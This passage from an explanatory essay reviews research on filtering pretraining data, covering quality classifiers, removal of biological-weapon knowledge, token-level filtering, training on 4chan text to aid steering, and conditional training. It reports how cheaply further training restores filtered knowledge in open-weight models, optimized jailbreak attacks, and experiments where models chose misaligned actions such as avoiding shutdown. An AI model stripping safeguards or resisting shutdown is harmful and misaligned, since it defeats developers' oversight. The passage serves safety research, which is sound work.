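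The gain from filtering with a classifier trained on questions and answers does not come from picking out web pages that contain the test questions. Li and colleagues deleted passages that matched questions from MMLU and another test, then trained a new model, and the MMLU score went from 51.8% to 52.7%.

Penedo and colleagues tested FineWeb in much the same way, using models with 1.71 billion parameters. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples and starting values, to reduce the effect of luck. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the most educational 9% or so of FineWeb, did much better on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. The choice of pipeline can also matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, it scored 41.9 on Core and 37.3% on MMLU. The same model trained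 on DCLM's data scored 48.9 and 50.8%.

With 2.6 trillion tokens, including the extra code and mathematics, a DCLM model of this size reached 63.7% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 2 had scored 45.8% after two trillion tokens. Llama 3, which is slightly larger, scored 66.2% after 15 trillion tokens and 6.6 times as much computing as the DCLM model. Meta has not published either training set and surely filtered both, so these figures compare one pipeline with another rather than filtered text with raw text. The experiments stopped at seven billion parameters, and whether such gains persist with much more computing power is a separate dispute.

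### Cheaper grades and smaller gains

Later pipelines, including those behind Nemotron-CC and the dataset for the open model Olmo 2, drew on DCLM's test bed or methods. Because grading text with a language model takes a lot of compute, much of the newer research focuses on getting more out of each grade.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to filter text without a trained classifier. A program converts each document into a list of 768 numbers, so that documents with similar content have similar lists. It then groups similar documents into clusters, and those into larger clusters, six levels deep. Starting at the top level, it draws 100 documents at random from a cluster and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash grade them from 0 to 5. It keeps the whole cluster if the average grade is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise it splits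 the cluster and repeats the process on each part. Gemini reads less than 10% of the text, so the program keeps or discards most documents based on the grades of similar ones.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, one billion and four billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. They drew the text from the Pile, C4 or FineWeb, either at random or with the filter. Across eight tests, filtering raised scores by an average of 1 to 5% in relative terms, so a model that would score 50% without the filter would score between 50.5% and 52.5% with it. This is a modest gain, although all three datasets had already been filtered.

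Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tried the FineWeb-Edu classifier. It did worse than their method with the two smaller models and about as well with the largest. They call this comparison inconclusive because Gemini supplied the grades for their filter and Llama 3 supplied them for FineWeb-Edu, so a better grader may explain their method's lead. In these experiments, the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised scores on ARC by 11% but changed scores on the other seven tests by about 1% or less, and five of those scores, including MMLU, fell slightly. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that Penedo and colleagues used a different model and a different amount of training, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

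### Removing a dangerous subject

A filter against a dangerous subject works like a quality filter in reverse. The developer trains a classifier on examples of the subject and deletes the documents that score high. Harmless documents on related science are hard to tell apart from dangerous ones, since a paper on vaccines shares much of its vocabulary with one on making a virus more contagious. The developer therefore tests the finished model on the dangerous subject, where it should do badly, and on related harmless subjects, where it should do as well as a model trained without the filter.

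Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried filtering at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute counted names from a list of sensitive terms. Another flagged a page if a language model specialized in dangerous documents predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The team had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmful and harmless ones.

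On these documents, the best classifier was Sonnet itself, given written rules, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. A much smaller model trained for the task scored 0.94. The team ran the smaller model over all the training data because Sonnet was too expensive.

They then trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data, drawing the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. At the threshold they selected, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing earns 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's above-chance score. Scores for prose, code, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly.

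The effect is real but small. The unfiltered model scored only a little better than guessing on the subject, and the filtered model kept two thirds of that lead. Another result casts doubt on classifiers' accuracy scores. When the team added Sonnet as a second step after the small classifier, the resulting models did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from the documents Claude had written for the test.

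O'Brien, Casper and colleagues got a larger effect with public data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The researchers, from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out knowledge related to biological weapons. They built a blocklist by having a language model extract key terms from 24,453 biology documents. The list has about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's announcement of the paper. About nine in ten documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass. The rest go to a classifier trained on expert-labelled examples. Because the classifier processes so few documents, filtering a collection of more than 400 million takes less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

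A program that always picks the longest answer gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio, the standard test of this knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no clear loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues took their questions from the same family of tests, so part of their models' scores may reflect similar shortcuts.

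*Deep Ignorance* is often cited as the main evidence that filtering works, but it only partly supports the idea that better classifiers made the difference. One of the filtered models used only the blocklist, which removed 8.42% of its pretraining documents. The other used the same blocklist for most of its training and added the classifier only for the final 50 billion tokens, where it cut deletions from 9.36% to 4.96% of documents. Word matching, as in C4, therefore did much of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues chose technical terms that rarely appear elsewhere, required two of them to flag a document, and accepted that they would delete a lot of harmless biology. They warn that these deletions may have side effects that standard tests miss.

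The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from the summary of a scientific paper, and the filtered models answered well when the summary was in the prompt. A model with a web search tool could find such summaries itself, although a person with the same tool could read them without the model's help. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous text, prevented these answers. The team also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

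Other groups will not easily repeat this work. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for the project, told Fortune (2025) that public experiments like this are rare because they are slow and expensive. Companies can afford them but seldom disclose how they prepare their data.

### Deleting words instead of documents

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest of it. A long, otherwise harmless document can also contain a few dangerous sentences that a document classifier misses, and a model can learn from very little text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its English training data.

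Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered single tokens. Their models were too small to have measurable knowledge of weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. They tested two versions, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the context, but the model is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so it no longer appears in the context either.

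Nobody had labelled text word by word, so Rathi and Radford made labels using a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. About 600 of these features responded to medical content. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This let them flag a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They used the labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of each word, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

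Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on text from FineWeb-Edu, using filters to remove medical content. At the largest size, they calculated that an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth as much computing to predict medical papers as poorly as a model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filter had more effect on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but did not affect other subjects.

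Across a range of thresholds, token filtering did less damage than document filtering to the model's ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability. It did so even though its classifier had a lower F1 score on web text, 0.89 compared with 0.94 for the document classifier. Wrongly filtering out a token removes only one word, rather than a whole page.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold, but this weakens the model in general. Rathi and Radford add that some influential tokens may get past a classifier because they don't look medical, and that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

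### Putting the removed knowledge back

Durability matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When people use a model through a company's website, the company can screen their questions and the model's answers. Someone who has downloaded the model can switch off any screening and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Safeguards added in post-training usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training. Filtering is attractive because it keeps the dangerous knowledge out of the model, so an attacker has to teach it from scratch.

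In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on weapons-related biology text for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly wore away circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard, but did not affect the filtered models. No model resisted an attacker who combined further training with documents in the prompt.

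Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for ordinary document filtering over a method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical ability took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after erasure, and 13 times as many after token removal.

Even a tenfold increase in resistance can be cheap to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting the text to train on, since even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

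Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how durable filtering is when the removed data is freely available. They used ESM-2, a family of models that learn from proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and the model learns to fill in hidden letters. Such models help with drug design but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers typically release them with open weights. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training data.

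The filter made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. It also had more effect on larger models. One test compares a model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without a filter, but by only 0.071 when the researchers had removed all viral proteins from the training data. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

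Most of the average loss on the mutation test came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model's score dropped by only 0.018. The unfiltered models had performed best on retroviruses, and filtering has little to remove when a model has learned little about a family. ESM-2 is also weaker on viruses than other protein models, and the researchers trained each version only once.

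They then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. For the largest model, full recovery on the measure that needed the most computing took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). That is 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, costing $47 to $79. The original training took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, so an attacker could undo the filter with less than half a percent of that computing.

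Recovery did take more compute in larger models. On the same measure, it took less than half an exaFLOP at 150 million parameters and between 4.1 and 4.6 at 650 million. The researchers had expected larger models to need less data because they learn faster, but larger models also had more to regain. If the trend continues, the compute required could become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. But Rathi and Radford found that their larger models needed a smaller share of the original training to recover, so it isn't safe to assume that size will solve the problem.

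Even data that the filter allows can restore some of the ability to predict viral mutations. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model.

An open-weight developer therefore cannot rely on filtering to stop every attacker. Viral sequences are in public databases, and an attacker who has them needs only modest computing power and some skill to undo the filtering. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes such filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. It also warns that language models can help people remove these safeguards, which lowers the skill required. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may also be necessary to restrict access to the models or the dangerous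 data. Restricting data looks promising, because their models became good at a viral family only by training on that family.

Filtering is more useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private, because the company decides who can train the model further. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could let trusted researchers use the model with a restricted library it can search, and give everyone else the same model without the library.

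### Why a subject is easier to remove than a trait

The filters that worked best against dangerous knowledge targeted a limited body of material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this explains why other teams got worse results from filtering out toxic text, and sometimes made their models easier to trick into harmful answers. Scientific facts are precise, and a model learns them from a small share of its documents, so it can't learn them if a developer deletes those documents. Rudeness and willingness to help with a crime don't depend on particular facts, and a model can piece them together from ordinary language. This hypothesis fits the protein results, where removing some viral families mostly left the model's ability with other families intact.

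Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few others. They similarly explain that this model had never seen most medical words, so it only needed to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text, by contrast, mostly consists of words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to learn the difference from how people use them. When Rathi and Radford asked for a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one.

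Screening text for dangerous content can also miss how the text affects a model's behaviour. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so that it acts against its developers' intentions.

Bias is an even less clearly bounded subject. A developer can list the terms that weapons researchers use, but no list of terms can identify the assumption that engineers are men. A model can learn that assumption just from how often the engineers in its training data are men.

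## The case for keeping bad text and correcting the model later

A developer who can't filter an attitude out of the training data could leave the data alone and correct the finished model, or the product built on it. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, made an early case for this in reply to Bender and colleagues. He agreed with most of their paper, but thought they assumed that a good language model should reflect the world as they would like it to be. He considered it at least as legitimate for a model to reflect its training text, slurs included. He also called the paper's focus on model size a distraction, since anyone can train a small model on bad text.

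### Slurs, fiction and scholarship

Goldberg pointed out that a model trained on data stripped of every slur and swear word would not be a model of English, because English has such words. A moderation tool built on such a model would also let abusive posts through, because the model would not recognize them.

Models also need the bad text for fiction and scholarship. Charles Bukowski wrote misogynist stories and J. D. Salinger used the word "fuck", and Goldberg saw no reason why a model should be unable to do the same. Scholars who compare bodies of text, or study past societies through their writing, need a model that has learned the prejudices in those texts, including subtle ones such as writing "woman doctors" where "doctors" would do.

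Goldberg accepted that such language is out of place in many products, perhaps most. He wanted developers to handle it separately in each application. He argued that whether a model should mirror language or improve on it is a political question, and so is who decides which words are slurs. He found the paper's answers North American and left-leaning.

Some commenters on Goldberg's post said that Bender and colleagues had described what could go wrong without prescribing how every model must behave. Goldberg added a note the next day accepting that the passage could be read as advice, in which case he had little objection to it. The commenters seem mostly right, since a developer could follow the paper's advice on documentation while using a dataset full of slurs.

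A more damaging reply was that web text is a poor sample of how people use language. The commenter DeNeutoy agreed that a language model should reflect real use, but doubted that one trained on raw web text would. He cited Bender's remark that web text is not a natural sample, and thought this a clearer source of bias than removing bad words. Another commenter, MadamePratolungo, gave the example of GPT-3, which associated Muslims with violence and terrorism, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims have nothing to do with either.

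Goldberg answered in April that he had meant a model of the data, not of the world. Text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit, which researchers sometimes want to model. His position is consistent, but it covers far fewer cases than his original argument seemed to, because hardly anyone who uses a general-purpose chatbot wants a model of Reddit. Rogers accepts his point for social research but notes that most systems are built for a task, and the natural mix of text may be wrong for it. For example, people's everyday questions are mostly about things like the time and the weather, so they would make poor training data for a system meant to answer harder questions.

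Goldberg also conceded that current models do not accurately reflect even their own training data. They probably produce common patterns too often and rare ones too seldom. If so, a model trained on a skewed collection that was left alone may be more skewed than the collection.

His critics' alternative, selecting text by hand, has a similar weakness. A later commenter, romanwerpachowski, pointed out that it can replace the web's accidental biases with the selector's prejudices. For example, someone who thinks Reddit is trash will decide that a small sample of it is enough.

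Common Crawl's director took a position close to Goldberg's when Baack interviewed the organization. The director opposed removing pages from the archive to change how language models behave, and said the change should happen "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". The director argued that machines should be allowed to read any web page that people may read. This position still permits filtering, because a developer who downloads the archive and filters the copy before training is also acting at the point of use. Goldberg goes further and would train the model on the bad text.

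### How toxic text could make a model easier to correct

In 2021 nobody had shown that a model trained on bad text could be corrected more easily than one trained without it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who are not the DCLM team, tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They built on earlier findings that post-training usually bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text but leaves them in place. They reasoned that if the knowledge is going to stay, it might be better for the model to have a clear concept of toxicity that a developer can find and suppress.

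Their explanation depends on how models store concepts. A model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, which specify a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for medical vocabulary, for example, pushing the activations away from toxicity will also damage the model's writing about medicine.

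Li and colleagues measure this overlap, which they call entanglement. For a concept *i* whose direction is the unit vector *v*ᵢ, it is

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to every other concept's and 1 if it lies along the same line as another's. If three concepts are spread evenly in a plane, each has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 20 degrees apart, both have an entanglement of 0.94, while the third can be as low as 0.17. The third concept is then easy to adjust without disturbing the others. In general, with *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least √[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)].

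To test whether frequency affects entanglement, the researchers trained tiny models with four dimensions on strings from three artificial sources, which had 12 features in total. They made one source scarcer than the others and trained ten models on each mixture. When its strings were scarce, its features were more entangled than the rest. As they added more of them, the entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a filter that makes toxic text scarce may leave a model's concept of toxicity more entangled with other concepts.

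### Models trained on 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with one billion parameters, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text was C4, and the toxic text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, which increased the total from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

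The added text did little harm to general ability. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. Toxic text also became steadily easier to detect from the models' activations. Simple classifiers using those activations told toxic from harmless text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none. The average gain was small, but more components reached high accuracy, and a developer needs only a few of these to steer a model.

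In steering, or inference-time intervention, the developer finds the direction for toxicity in selected components of the model and shifts their activations the opposite way at every step as the model writes. The researchers steered 30 components and tried three steering strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one.

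They tested each model on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences meant to elicit toxic continuations. The table gives the output's toxicity scores from Perspective API, on a scale of 0 to 100. It also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much each correction damaged the model. "Clean" means the training data had no 4chan text, and "toxic" means it had 10%.

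| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, toxic | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
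| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After each correction, it was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The prompt had no real effect on the clean model's RealToxicityPrompts score but nearly halved the 4chan model's.

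The best steering results come with a large loss of general ability. Strong steering raises the loss of the model trained on 4chan from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it gives to the correct next token falls from about 7% to 4% (as a geometric average). It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the clean model with strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers trained their activation classifiers on ToxiGen, which may help explain why steering worked so much better there.

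The DPO result is stronger evidence. After DPO, a standard post-training method, the two models had nearly the same loss, but the one trained on 4chan had less than half the other's toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on 4chan helped only slightly.

The benefit peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Above that share, steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the clean model. With DPO, toxicity scores were lowest at 10% on one test and 15% on the other, and both were higher at 20%. Li and colleagues do not recommend a 25% share, and say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

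The researchers also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by text that a program had optimized to make the model comply. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the model trained on 4chan. The difference is 15 requests and could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time on both models.

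### Larger models and other faults

A model with one billion parameters, trained on some 20 billion tokens, is very small by current standards, and the entanglement argument doesn't settle what happens in larger models. When there are many more concepts than dimensions, the minimum overlap is roughly 1/√*M*, so a model with four times as many dimensions could have half the overlap. That would leave less for toxic text to improve. But larger models also learn more concepts, and the tiny test models had nearly twice the minimum overlap. Li and colleagues list the effect in larger models as an open question.

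It is also unclear whether the share or the total amount of toxic text matters. If the share matters, a developer training on 20 trillion tokens would need two trillion tokens of abuse, which is more text than all of FineWeb-Edu. If the amount matters, filtered datasets may already contain enough. At its middle setting, the example filter would leave 32 billion harmful tokens in a collection the size of FineWeb, more than Li and colleagues used in total. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models tolerate junk text, but a model that tolerates such text does not necessarily become easier to correct because of it.

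Nobody seems to have repeated the 4chan experiment at a larger scale, but two studies from early 2026 tested related ideas. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a further 50 billion tokens. For one model, they added invented documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, which made up about 1% of the tokens. They then gave the models scenarios with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown.

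Before post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action on 51% of questions related to those documents, compared with 45% for an ordinary model. The two models did not differ on other questions. After identical post-training, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that the mechanism Li and colleagues described may be responsible. But some models given such documents only near the end of pretraining were still more misaligned after post-training. These results are weak support because the team trained each model only once and could not explain several of the patterns.

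Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and found that those trained only on safe text were the least safe before post-training. They consider this consistent with Li and colleagues. But they trained their other models on examples of refusals and on harmful text that a language model had rewritten with warnings, not on raw abuse. The result suggests that a model benefits from learning about harmful subjects, which it could do without text from 4chan.

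The benefit of keeping bad text may be specific to traits such as toxicity. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data without medical content could still tell medical words from others almost as well as an unfiltered model. Refusal training worked well after token removal, but a model trained with document filtering refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. So even for a body of knowledge, whether filtering hinders later refusal training depends on how the developer filters. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed, because harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it.

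The evidence on bias is thinner. ToxiGen covers hostility towards particular groups, at least as Perspective API rates it. But to steer a model, a developer needs labelled examples with and without the fault, and a bias in the proportions of a collection doesn't show up in any single example.

Li and colleagues studied only toxicity and left other faults, such as falsehood, to future work. Researchers first developed inference-time intervention to make models more truthful, so a usable direction for truthfulness may exist. But a model that reads a false claim thousands of times may simply learn it, and whoever corrects the model later has to know that the claim is false.

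### How well corrections last

The approach depends on post-training, which *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts at the last 1% of training tokens. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses data compression to explain why further training erodes safeguards so easily. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. Further training harms a model's ability to compress small datasets more than large ones, so the model forgets its smaller set of alignment examples sooner than its pretraining text and drifts back towards what it learned in pretraining. The effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the same work also found that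 models given more good examples behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later trained on bad ones.

If this holds for the largest models, it is a serious problem for anyone who plans to leave toxic text in, because that text would be part of what the model drifts back to. The theory relies on an assumption about how data is distributed, and its authors did not test it across all of training. Li and colleagues attacked their models through prompts but did not test whether the corrections survived further training.

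Post-training can also leave some misaligned behavior uncorrected. Tice and colleagues trained their ordinary model on about four billion tokens of example conversations, then applied DPO. Even with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time. The safety examples were mostly about toxicity and misuse by users, so including more about AI systems seeking power might have reduced that rate further.

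Some of the correction can start before post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models whose pretraining ended with 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. After the same post-training, the measured loss of refusals on one test was 51.2 with web text and 35.7 with safety text. A single pass through 219 million tokens of safety text worked about as well. A developer could keep the bad text and still end pretraining with safety text.

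Steering is especially easy to undo in an open-weight model, because it is a separate step that users can leave out when they run the model. In the 4chan experiment, the model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts without steering and 31.2 with it. Users could presumably also steer the activations toward toxicity, and a cleaner direction for toxicity would make that easier too.

### Who does the correcting

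Goldberg proposed that corrections be made separately for each application. Everyone who builds one would then have to define the unwanted behaviour, test for it and keep checking. A large company can afford that more easily than a school or a small charity.

Baack objects to this approach because of the burden it puts on workers. When filters leave in a lot of toxic text, developers rely more on post-training with people's ratings of answers. For general-purpose products, this means moderation by data workers, often in precarious jobs. He also doubts that such methods can contain the toxicity as models grow.

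Filtering also relies on human raters, who labeled the comments used to train Perspective API. But a developer can reuse a toxicity classifier on many datasets, whereas each new model produces new answers for someone to check. Steering needs fewer labels. Li and colleagues trained their activation classifiers on 8,960 texts that people had already rated. Some post-training also uses ratings from other AI models, so workers have less abuse to read.

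## The case for rewriting, labelling or adding text

Instead of deleting bad text, a developer can label it so that the model learns which parts to avoid, have a language model rewrite it, or leave it in and add text that shows something better. People who favour these methods object that a filter removes the useful parts of a page along with the bad ones, and that a model that never sees a fault learns nothing about it.

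Deletion also wastes text. Su, Kong and colleagues point out in *Nemotron-CC* that filters as strict as FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's leave too little text for a training run of 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3.1's. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that some projects discard up to 99% of their text, and cites a forecast that developers will run out of web text between 2026 and 2032.

Suppose a web page gives this household advice: "To get mould off a bathroom wall, spray it with white vinegar, wait an hour and scrub. Tenants never bother, because they are lazy pigs. For a bad patch, add bleach to the vinegar." The advice about vinegar is useful, the remark about tenants is abusive, and the tip about bleach is dangerous because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. A toxicity filter deletes the whole page if it detects the insult, and otherwise keeps all of it, including the bleach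 tip. Filtering single tokens, as Rathi and Radford did, could remove the insult alone, but the model still wouldn't learn that anything had been wrong.

### Labelling each sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a form of labelling called conditional training. They split each document into sentences and scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier. They put a "good" marker before every sentence that scored well enough and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trained on all of this text, including the markers, so it learned what kind of sentence tends to follow each marker. They then started prompts to the finished model with the "good" marker. Marking single sentences worked much better than marking whole documents.

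An ordinary model learns *p*(*x*), the probability of a text *x*. With markers, it can also estimate the probability of a text given that it is good, which is

*p*(*x* | good) = *p*(good | *x*) *p*(*x*) / *p*(good).

A perfect learner would write much the same text whether it was trained on labelled sentences and then asked for good ones, or trained on a collection with the bad sentences deleted. The argument for labels is that real models learn imperfectly from limited data, and they can pick up grammar and facts from the bad sentences too.

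On the mould page, the classifier would mark the vinegar advice as good and the insult as bad. It would probably mark the bleach sentence as good too, because its wording is polite. A model prompted with the "good" marker would then avoid the insult but might still recommend the mixture.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with plain filtering and three other methods. They tried to prevent toxic language, leaks of personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. For filtering, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest until the model had seen as many tokens as with the other methods. The models were very small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text.

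Conditional training, which adds markers to the training text, was the most effective method for reducing toxicity and personal information, and filtering was second. Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering was the most effective method for improving code style. But on personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, judging by how far each model's predictions differed from those of a much stronger OpenAI model. That is a rough measure, and filtering did better on a more practical test. When the models had 100 attempts at each programming problem, the filtered model solved as many as the ordinary one, and the conditionally trained model solved fewer.

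Filtering and conditional training also made the models much harder to prompt into producing bad output. Korbak and colleagues had another language model search over ten rounds for prompts that would draw it out. The filtered and conditionally trained models' scores for bad output stayed well below the ordinary model's, but their scores were still rising when the search ended.

The same classifier marked the training text and graded the output, so the experiment can't reveal the classifier's own biases. Filtering has the same problem, but labels are easier to revise. Labelling also keeps the text in the training data, so a moderation tool built on the model could recognize abuse, as Goldberg wanted.

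The experiment also bears on whether to correct a model later. On personal information, a model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, while one trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018 (lower is better). Korbak and colleagues mention that Google later got good results on toxicity in its PaLM 2 model by marking only a fraction of the pretraining text.

### Rephrasing weak pages

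Researchers first used rewriting to make badly written pages more useful for training, and later applied it to harmful ones. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B, an open model, paraphrase passages from C4. They asked it for high-quality English like Wikipedia's, text a toddler could understand, terse and difficult prose, or questions with answers. They limited passages to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when it rephrased longer ones. They mixed the rephrased text half and half with the originals so that a model trained on it could still handle typing errors and other messy text.

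Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text from the C4 dataset. On eight tests of general understanding, a model trained on half of C4 averaged 47.4% and one trained on all of it averaged 47.3%, so doubling the web text did not raise the average. A model trained on the half plus rephrased versions of it averaged 49.4%. On five tests of specialist knowledge, the same three models scored 43.1%, 43.5% and 45.5%. The researchers estimate that rephrasing made training about three times as fast, but they say it cannot supply new knowledge.

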